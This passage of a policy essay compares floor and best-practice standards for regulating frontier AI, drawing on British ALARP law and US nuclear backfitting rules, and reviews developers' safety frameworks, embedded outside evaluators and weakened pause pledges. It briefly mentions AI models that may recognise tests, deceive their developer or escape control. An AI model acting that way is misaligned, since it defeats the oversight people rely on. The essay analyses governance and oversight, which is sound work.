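A law that required every company to adopt every leading practice would triple the median score, to 54%. That would be a big improvement if scores follow safety at all closely. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance has the highest composite score because companies can borrow risk committees and auditors from banks, whereas good ways of analysing AI risk may not exist yet. A best-practice rule can make companies copy a method that one of them already uses, but it can't help where nobody has invented one.

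The benchmark is aspirational, and part of the composite's 46-point shortfall reflects how young the field is, so the shortfall does not mean that 46% of the danger remains. The criteria on which every company failed are more informative. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write. Even the composite therefore requires little or nothing on those points. If those protections are necessary, lawmakers have to derive the requirements from another source, such as other industries or an estimate of the harm.

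The scores are also based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The reviewers checked whether a framework described a process but couldn't tell whether the process was any good. SaferAI, the reviewers' organisation, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

The results of a comparison depend heavily on how detailed it is. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted how many of the same twelve companies' policies contained each of nine elements. All twelve companies had safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and nine specified how often they would test. Eight gave conditions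 for halting development, and seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests.

Each of the nine elements appeared in more than half of the policies, so a law requiring all nine would mostly codify existing practice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft already had all nine, but Stelling and colleagues scored these six companies between 18% and 34%. A company can include a section on halting development, for example, and still leave itself free to continue.

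The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies' conduct as well as their policies. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3 and absolute standards rather than a curve. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very advanced systems, no company did better than a D+. Combining the best score from each of the six domains would give a grade barely higher than Anthropic's, since Anthropic leads in five of them.

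### The case for following the leaders

If one company has a safeguard, its competitors cannot easily claim that the safeguard is impossible. That is an advantage over a floor, which a legislature might set at a level nobody can reach. The argument is strongest when somebody has checked that the safeguard is in place and works. In Stelling and colleagues' review, companies outside the five leading developers got the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The leaders could learn from those companies, but another explanation the reviewers offer is that companies with less capable models are under less pressure to carry out what they promise. A smaller company may also be unable to afford a safeguard that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can.

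A best-practice rule also makes use of what developers know. They see the attacks on their models and the safeguards that failed, and a regulator may lack both the staff and the access to learn this independently. The history of the Clean Air Act supports this argument, since regulators made much more progress by asking which plants were cleanest than by asking what dose was safe. However, the EPA could measure chimney emissions, and nobody can yet measure AI safeguards as reliably.

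The third advantage is that the requirement can rise as the field improves, without a new law, but only if someone keeps recalculating it. Courts have held that the EPA does not have to redo its best-performer calculation when it reviews an old standard, so a best-practice rule can end up requiring the practices of the year it was written.

The field can also get worse. Of the eight companies in the winter 2025 edition of the Index, four got a lower grade in summer 2026 and only Meta got a higher one. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may explain part of the fall. But the Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger line. Some pointed to what competitors might do. METR's comparison, which predates Anthropic's change, had recorded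 conditions for halting development at all four. A rule that tied every company to the leaders' pause commitments would have been stricter in December 2025 than in July 2026, although models became more dangerous in between.

### Objections

The leading companies may end up writing their own rules. Much of the written guidance comes from the industry, including a series of best practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members could recommend what they already do and leave out what would be expensive, or recommend something they can easily afford but that would ruin a newcomer, such as a permanent team of fifty testers. A regulator can reduce the problem by choosing the practices itself and judging them on measured results. It should also look beyond the companies with the strongest models. Amazon, which isn't among the five leaders, had the most detailed account of how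 it protects model weights. These steps don't help much if every company is doing badly, which is why Hand refused to let an industry set its own test.

Companies may hide better methods if a method becomes compulsory as soon as a regulator hears of it. Soviet factory managers similarly held back output because planners raised the target for any factory that beat it. The strength of this incentive depends on the benchmark. Under the five-source rule, a developer that cuts its jailbreak rate from 4% to 1% lowers the limit by only a fifth of that improvement, from 7% to 6.4%, and still complies comfortably. Under a best-performer rule, a leader that goes from 1% to 0.5% binds itself and everyone else to 0.5%, and cannot later drop the safeguard if it annoys customers.

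The leader might still publicise the method, because its rivals would have to spend more to catch up. Lawmakers can also give innovators some time. For large categories, the Clean Air Act excludes plants that only recently reached the lowest achievable emission rate, so their success does not immediately tighten the limit for everyone. The five-source rule for small categories has no such exclusion, even though each company has more influence on the limit in a small industry.

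I find the third objection the hardest to answer. → 

Comparing companies will not reveal a flaw they all share. If all eight developers in the example had trained their safeguards on the same public collection of attacks, a single new attack might get past every one of them, including the one at 1%. Current practice has at least one shared weakness. In Stelling and colleagues' review, the median company scored 6% on measures against loss of control, and the best scored 30%. Expert consensus can partly remedy this because experts can recommend what no company does, but many of the experts work at the companies or trained with people who do. Outsiders with enough access to look for shared flaws would help more.

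### Embedded evaluators: a practice that spread

In autumn 2026 two companies began to give outsiders that kind of access. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company for weeks or months and can see internal tests, models during training and how the company uses its own systems. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late because a model can do serious damage inside the company before release, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model may recognise a test.

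Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Under the earlier, much tighter terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it made no redactions.

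OpenAI followed 32 days later, a much shorter gap than the one between Anthropic's and Meta's safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

OpenAI's version of embedded evaluation was weaker than Anthropic's original, at least in access. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

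Anthropic's arrangement has limits too. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

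A regulator could combine parts of these arrangements. It might copy the employee-like access Anthropic gave, OpenAI's conflict-of-interest disclosures, and the right OpenAI gave Apollo to explain publicly what limited its work. In 2025, all twelve frameworks scored zero on not interfering with outside evaluators' findings, so a regulator writing a best-practice rule then would have had no such commitment to copy.

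Imitation was probably not the only reason the practice spread. Both companies had also promised, under a White House accord on superintelligence, to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A company might meet that deadline with a six-week pilot unless the government specifies what an auditor must be able to see and publish.

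## Rules that combine a floor with a duty to do better

A floor standard gives a developer no reason to exceed the minimum, and a best-practice standard allows unsafe practices if the whole industry follows them. A lawmaker can use both. The floor forbids risks that are too high, whatever the excuse, and best practice helps determine how much more a developer must do once it is above the floor.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explained in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) why it combines three tests for risk instead of relying on one. A fixed limit on risk often leads regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk. Demanding the state of the art ignores cost, and would require furniture factories to be as clean as those that make medicines.

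### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually call this reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE sorts risks into three bands, according to one person's chance of dying from the activity in a year:

| Yearly risk of death | How the regulator treats it |
|---|---|
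| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is ALARP |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable, though the legal duty still applies |

Under a separate limit for disasters, an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site should have no more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year. HSE took this figure from a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. A legislature would have to make a similar political decision before an AI regulator could borrow the method.

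#### The gross disproportion test

As HSE explains the test, a company in the middle band must keep adding safeguards until the money, time and trouble needed for the next one would be *grossly disproportionate* to its benefit. The test comes from a 1949 case about whether the National Coal Board should have secured the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The company has to prove the disproportion, and cannot plead that it is short of money.

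Nobody has set how large a disproportion must be to count as "gross". HSE's rules of thumb allow costs of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, two times for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the example of a chemical plant that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. Over the plant's 25-year life, that comes to 1 in 4,000. Multiplying the harm by that chance gives the benefit of eliminating the risk, in 2003 prices:

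| Harm from an explosion | People | Value of preventing each case | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

With a factor of ten, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 on a safeguard that eliminated the risk. It would have to buy one that cost £50,000, more than five times the benefit, but could refuse one that cost £500,000.

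The disaster limit matters when the risk is higher. Suppose instead that the explosion would kill 50 people and had a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening each year, which is over the limit. Reducing the chance to 1 in 5,000 would save an expected 0.06 lives over 25 years, worth about £84,000. Even if the company had to spend up to ten times that amount, the cost test would let it refuse a £2 million safeguard. But HSE doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as justification for an intolerable risk, so the company would normally have to buy the safeguard, find a cheaper one that works, or stop. Once the chance was down to 1 in 5,000, the company would still have to make every further improvement that passed the cost test.

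#### Good practice, which need not be the best

Most companies never do this arithmetic. Inspectors usually compare what a company does with *relevant good practice*, meaning the measures the regulator already accepts as making that kind of risk ALARP. They look for it first in official codes and guidance, then in documents from standards bodies and industry groups, and last in unwritten habits. A company may use other measures if it can show they work at least as well.

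The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees British nuclear sites, says in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025) that good practice is enough to meet the legal duty, while best practice may go beyond it. HSE adds that a practice can be universal in an industry and still not be good. The benchmark is therefore closer to expert consensus than to industry custom or the best performer. Under a similar AI rule, a small developer wouldn't have to match every precaution the richest company takes.

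Good practice is less useful for new technology. ONR treats it as only a starting point in novel cases, where the company has to make a more detailed argument of its own. Frontier AI developers would often be in that position, and would need probability estimates that they mostly don't have.

#### How firm are the limits?

British regulators rarely need the upper limits. In 1999–2000, a construction worker's yearly risk of death at work was about 1 in 21,000, far below the 1 in 1,000 limit, so most of the pressure to reduce risk came from the duty to do better. Upper limits would probably matter more for frontier AI, because nobody can yet show that its risks are far below any such limit.

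These limits are also weaker than a statutory floor. HSE calls them guidelines to apply with common sense, and ONR treats them as separate from the legal duty. A company can meet that duty by doing everything reasonably practicable, even if the remaining risk is unacceptable. An AI law could close this gap by making the limit binding as well as the duty.

The bias towards safety in the middle band may not last. In November 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate", according to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*. A court had already called the older test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. If "proportionate" came to mean that costs may not exceed benefits, the company in the first chemical example would have to spend only about £9,300 instead of £93,000. Dalton Nuclear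 Institute's *A radical reset* (2026) reports that the government accepted all the recommendations, and World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the planned completion date.

### Adequate protection in American nuclear law

American nuclear law separates the two duties more sharply. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure "adequate protection" of the public. Another part of the Act allows, but doesn't require, the NRC to demand more.

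In 1985 the NRC issued a rule on *backfitting*, which means ordering changes to a plant it has already licensed. Plant owners had to meet the existing standard of adequate protection regardless of cost, but the NRC intended to consider cost when deciding what "adequate" should mean in future. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, challenged the rule in court.

The federal appeals court in Washington struck it down in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The majority held that the NRC may not consider cost when it defines adequate protection or applies that definition to a plant, whatever "pleas of poverty" the owner makes. But adequate protection doesn't mean zero risk, and above that level the NRC may use strict cost-benefit analysis. Judge Williams agreed about cost-benefit analysis above that level but declined to join what he called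 the court's "extended dictum" on adequate protection, because the two sides did not dispute what that part of the Act meant.

The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the same court upheld it the next year. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting*, as of July 2026, works like this:

1. If a plant needs a change to provide adequate protection, the NRC must order it, whatever it costs.
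2. If several methods would provide adequate protection, the owner can ordinarily choose. When the NRC has to choose for the owner, it may take cost into account.
3. If the plant already complies with the rules and provides adequate protection, the NRC may order an improvement only if it would substantially increase safety and the benefit would justify the cost.

The court had recognized that an official who cannot excuse one company from a security requirement could instead let cost influence the floor unnoticed, by defining "adequate" security as whatever the industry can afford. The revised rule prevents this by exempting any redefinition of adequate protection from the cost test. The outcome still depends heavily on how officials classify a measure. They have a reason to call a measure they want necessary for adequate protection, and they can call one they don't want an extra. The NRC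 must document its reasons when it skips the cost test, which makes it easier to challenge a claim that a measure is necessary.

Best practice has a smaller role in US nuclear regulation than in Britain. The NRC adopted its first backfitting rule in 1970 because engineers kept inventing new safety features. Newer designs are a source of possible improvements to older plants, but an owner doesn't have to adopt a feature just because the leading plants have it.

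In Britain, the company would have to buy the £50,000 safeguard unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the £9,283 benefit. Under the American test for safeguards beyond the floor, the regulator couldn't order it, because the cost exceeds the benefit. An AI law on the American model would therefore depend much more than one on the British model on where the regulator put the floor.

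### A version for AI

The advocacy group ARI has published probably the fullest design of this kind for AI, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published shortly before, ARI complained that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments, with no external standard to stop it.

ARI's blueprint covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework covering five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle. It would consider what developers promise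 and publish, what government testers and independent researchers find, and what examiners learn inside the companies. But it would make its own judgement instead of averaging industry custom or adopting industry best practice, and it could require more than has been proven feasible.

Under these standards, the regulator may relax a technical requirement when safety science improves, but may never leave the public with a smaller safety margin than in the previous cycle. For example, it could stop requiring staff to read every suspicious biology conversation once an automated filter caught more of them than staff did, but it could not raise the accepted yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. As models become more dangerous, developers would usually need stronger safeguards to keep the same margin.

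Like a floor, this standard would stay where it was if every other company halved its safety spending. But if one company demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could raise the minimum for everyone, even though the harm to be prevented was unchanged. The standard can therefore also work like a best-practice standard when the industry improves.

The regulator can apply the ratchet only as precisely as it can measure the margin. Suppose it discovers that it overestimated the number of would-be attackers tenfold. It could argue that looser safeguards would keep risk within the old limit, or that loosening them would give up protection the public already has. ARI's wording supports both readings, since it allows technical requirements to relax but bars standards from ever falling below a level already set. A regulator that cannot easily undo a mistake may also set its first standards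 too low. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which limits how long a mistake could last.

Under ARI's proposal, a developer would have to meet the minimum and keep any further promises in its own framework. Complying would not give it immunity from lawsuits, so a court could still find it negligent, as in *The T.J. Hooper*. But ARI proposes no general duty to take every reasonably practicable precaution (an ALARP duty), and no duty like the one in the July FRONTIER Act to adopt widely accepted best practices. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise only the minimum. Adding an ALARP duty to the federal standards would remove most of the advantage of doing so.

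### Who decides what is adequate?

ARI distinguishes *compliance assurance*, which checks whether a developer follows its published framework, from *adequacy assurance*, which checks whether that framework meets the federal minimum. If a developer promises in its framework to make 1,000 attempts to break a model's safeguards before each release, compliance assurance checks whether it made them, and adequacy assurance checks whether 1,000 is enough. Even if no attempt succeeded, by the rule of three the test would rule out only safeguard failure rates above about 3 in 1,000.

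Government examiners would at first both check compliance and judge adequacy. If enough competent private verifiers emerged, they could take over much of the compliance work, one kind of risk at a time. Eventually, two verifiers would check compliance for each kind of risk, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. Developers would pay the verifiers through a fund run by the regulator. The government would still do some compliance examinations and would never delegate judgements of adequacy.

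This division is sensible. A verifier can check whether a test took place without deciding how much danger the public should accept, and its interest in repeat business makes it badly placed to decide that. The government would need to hire people who understand frontier models as well as the developers do, and ARI wants dedicated funding and hiring powers for this. The regulator would also be judging frameworks against standards it wrote, and might be slow to notice if those standards were too weak.

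In Britain, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) concluded that the government, not individual regulators, must define how much risk is tolerable. Congress could likewise set the maximum acceptable chance of a mass-casualty attack and leave the regulator to work out which safeguards would keep the risk within that limit. Voters would then know that Congress was responsible for the limit.

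### When two safety aims conflict

Suppose a developer could give outside researchers direct access to a model's weights. They would be more likely to notice that the model was deceiving its developer, but each extra person with access would also make theft easier. In this made-up example, every disaster would be equally severe:

| Yearly chance of a disaster from | Without access | With access |
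|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Stolen weights | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Either (approximately) | 11 in 10,000 | 6 in 10,000 |

Access nearly halves the total risk but doubles the risk from theft. A ratchet applied to each danger separately could forbid the change, while a ratchet on the total risk would allow it. ARI doesn't specify which it intends.

When a safety measure creates a different hazard, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects the company to make both risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The company should drop the measure if the new risk, even when properly controlled, is greater than the risk the measure was meant to prevent. For instance, builders put up screens to protect passers-by from falling objects, but the workers who install the screens might fall. An AI developer following this procedure would give researchers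 access and take every reasonably practicable step against theft, such as making them work on the developer's own machines. It would also need to check that the risk from theft was still below any limit set for that risk.

### When no known method is good enough

Under a floor that ignores cost, a plant may still have a safety problem that nobody knows how to solve at any price. In that case, American nuclear law doesn't let the owner operate the plant. The 1987 ruling drew on a 1961 Supreme Court case in which a company had permission to build a reactor before anyone had established that it would be safe to run. The company was building at its own risk, and the regulator could not count the money already spent as a reason to license the plant.

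ARI would similarly have developers write stopping conditions into their frameworks. For example, a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate should halt development or deployment until someone resolves it. This gives the developer a strong reason to pay for the missing research. But ARI sets no deadline for resolving the dispute. Its emergency orders, by contrast, need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. A regulator could therefore stop a model for longer by questioning its safeguards than by declaring an emergency. A deadline for a reasoned decision, with a right of appeal, would help, provided the halt stayed in force in the meantime.

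Shutting down a facility or model doesn't always make it safe. When the risk from an ageing nuclear facility becomes intolerable, ONR expects the operator to shut it down unless there is no safer alternative. The exception makes sense for a site that remains dangerous after it stops operating. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but someone could still steal the weights, so the developer might have to delete them or move them offline to meet the floor.

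An AI law might need a similar exception, for instance if hospitals and power companies were using a model to repair software flaws that attackers were about to exploit. But any developer facing a halt could claim that a less careful rival would release something worse. If the regulator accepted that argument, the floor would again depend on what other companies did.

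## What AI companies' safety frameworks require

Several developers' safety frameworks already include an exception based on the argument about careless rivals, but the international commitment that many of these frameworks are supposed to carry out does not.

### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework setting thresholds above which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. According to the UK government's announcement, each company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

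The commitments that AI companies signed at the Seoul summit have the form of a floor standard. But according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable. One signatory could therefore accept a hundred times as much risk as another without either breaking its commitments.

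The signatories also affirmed that they would follow current best practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses and securing unreleased weights. They did not specify whose practices counted as best or promise to stop if they fell short of them, so only the floor part of the commitments can require them to halt a model.

The 16 companies were supposed to publish their thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025. METR's March 2025 list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has frameworks from ten of them, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Samsung and Zhipu.ai were missing. Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, makes the open-weight GLM models.

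### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its policy eight months before the Seoul summit and has revised it eight times since. For the first two and a half years, the revisions changed how Anthropic would meet its floor standard but kept its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced detailed lists of safeguards with descriptions of what the safeguards had to achieve. It also extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, and dropped a sixfold buffer from its testing method because the science was too immature to justify a precise figure. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people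 getting past the safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect this danger. The standard was still a floor, but Anthropic had lowered part of it eight days before first applying it, to Claude Opus 4.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy changed the kind of standard it sets. Version 3.4, from July, has the same structure, and Anthropic's policy page, updated on December 2, still lists it as current.

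#### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever anyone else does, from "more ambitious industry-wide recommendations". It sets them side by side for each danger. Three of the four look like this:

| If a model could | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
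|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and warn policymakers of specific threats | Make the same argument to a higher standard, covering well-resourced attackers |
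| Automate AI research | Log and check all critical development work, run ambitious security projects, and publish reports that outsiders review | Make a strong argument that covers top-tier states, malicious insiders and the model itself |

The requirements in the right-hand column are floor standards, because they would not loosen if other companies cut their safety budgets. Anthropic expects that meeting them for the second and third dangers will take roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to stop most ordinary operations by the world's most capable state hackers.

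Anthropic writes of the recommendations in this column that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It expects to keep meeting the one for known weapons but doesn't guarantee it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the old policy presented some of these recommendations as things Anthropic would do by itself.

The middle column is harder to classify. By promising to maintain or improve on ASL-3, Anthropic commits to at least match its own past practice. That standard would not loosen if rivals became careless, but it is based on the safeguards Anthropic had in 2025, which may or may not be enough for a model from 2027.

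#### What became of the pause

Anthropic moved its promise to delay into an appendix, where it depends on Anthropic's competitors. The promise applies only once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a *highly capable* model, meaning one that reaches the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone | Floor, while the lead lasts |
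| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until it matches or exceeds their risk reduction | Best practice |
| A close race with at least one careless competitor, or too little evidence to tell | None, though it "would strongly consider pausing" | Neither |

Anthropic also commits to a best-practice standard for individual safeguards, with a cost limit. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at comparable cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

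The third row probably fits late 2026 best, since several companies are close together and some have poor safety records. A promise to stop would require the greatest sacrifice in this situation, so outsiders would learn the most from it. The exception for rivals that Stelling and colleagues found in Anthropic's previous policy applied only if a rival was careless. Anthropic now promises to delay only if it has evidence that it has a clear lead or that its rivals are careful. It expects that it often won't be able to tell, and in those cases it has made no firm promise.

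The definition of "highly capable" narrows the promise further. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles, meaning two years' progress in one, for reasons that plausibly include automation. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times more effective in a year, doubling would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective. In July Anthropic added that steady progress doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI, because such a trend might simply continue. A model dangerous only in biology would trigger none of the promised delays in the table.

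Some requirements are procedural. Anthropic must publish a report on its risks every three to six months. If it concludes that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly because rivals would impose most of that risk anyway, it must compare itself with those rivals and list what it did to get governments to act. If that argument is a major part of the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve. Anthropic must get outside review of a report if the trust asks for it, or if the report involves a highly capable model and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions.

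Anthropic also sets itself public goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". In February it set a goal of building, by January 2027, a method of finding jailbreaks in its weapons filters that was at least as good as all the outside hackers it pays to look for them. It finished in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic based the target on the best testers it knew of, so it didn't have to decide how many jailbreaks would be too many.

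#### Is the argument for going on any good?

Anthropic said it made the change because total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped and the others didn't, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

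Whether the world would be more dangerous if Anthropic stopped depends on how much the risk from other companies would change, which nobody has measured. Suppose Anthropic's models carry a yearly disaster risk of 1 in 1,000, and everyone else's together carry 9 in 1,000. If Anthropic stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from about 10 in 1,000 to 9. Stopping increases the total only if it raises the others' risk by more than a ninth. That could happen if customers moved to less careful companies and used their models for more dangerous work, or if the others had been relying on Anthropic's safety research. But the others might also slow down if they faced less competition.

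In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive offers some evidence that the company influences its rivals (Amodei, 2026). He recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few had done so, those companies nearly always became much more interested in the practice. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, which counts against his argument. His evidence is anecdotal and he has an interest in the outcome, but the spread of embedded evaluators this autumn is consistent with his conclusion.

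Critics think the influence mostly runs the other way. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute published a statement in November condemning Anthropic for racing to build AI that can improve itself. Even if Amodei is right about his own company, every developer that considers itself more careful than average can reason the same way and decide to continue. A regulator could ask all of them to stop at once, which is why Anthropic wants third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

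### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The trial version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023) set a floor for both release and development. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. Version 2 of the framework (OpenAI, 2025) replaced this scale with two capability thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

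Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI cannot release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. One test for the Critical threshold in self-improvement is whether AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

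At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has *specified* safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is the plainest stopping rule that any of the three leading companies has published, but it is weaker than it looks because OpenAI can end the halt by writing that standard. A separate clause requires safeguards to be good enough during development, but OpenAI also judges whether they are.

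The framework gives no number for the risk that remains after OpenAI has "sufficiently" minimized it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that, without a stated level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". I think this criticism applies more to the High threshold than to the Critical one, because employees and evaluators can observe a halt at the Critical threshold regardless of what "sufficiently" means.

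OpenAI considers other developers' conduct in two ways. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that recommends whether to release a model, always weighs the "baseline risk from other deployments." A separate clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm this rigorously, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

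Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 50%. OpenAI could argue that attackers will use the rival's model anyway, and relax its own safeguards to 90%. If the rival later improved to 95%, OpenAI would have to go above 95% again. Two companies with this clause could not drive each other's safeguards down, because neither may fall below the other. But a careless third company could let both relax to just above its own level. A best-practice standard would instead hold them to the level of the most careful developer.

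OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for which dangers to track. No clause in OpenAI's framework requires it to keep up if either company improves.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a document, separate from its Preparedness Framework, showing how it complies with Californian and European law. It said some of its internal practices under the framework go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents. A company that separates its documents this way can change its most ambitious promises without revising what it wrote for regulators.

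### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its safety framework since May 2024. The current one is version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. Like the other two companies, Google sets levels of dangerous capability and plans safeguards for models that reach them.

The clearest floor in Google DeepMind's framework concerns theft. Version 3.1 raised the security standard for misuse risks to Security Level 2+, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google defines this standard by the attackers it must stop: it starts from RAND's second level, which is aimed at opportunistic professional hackers, and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google added the insider protections a year after Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from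 the threats ASL-3 must protect against.

The same analysis finds the new governance section thin and notes that Google still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. Google warned in the February 2025 version that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols. That would make the whole framework conditional on competitors' actions, while OpenAI's clause affects only the safeguards in one area of capability.

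### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

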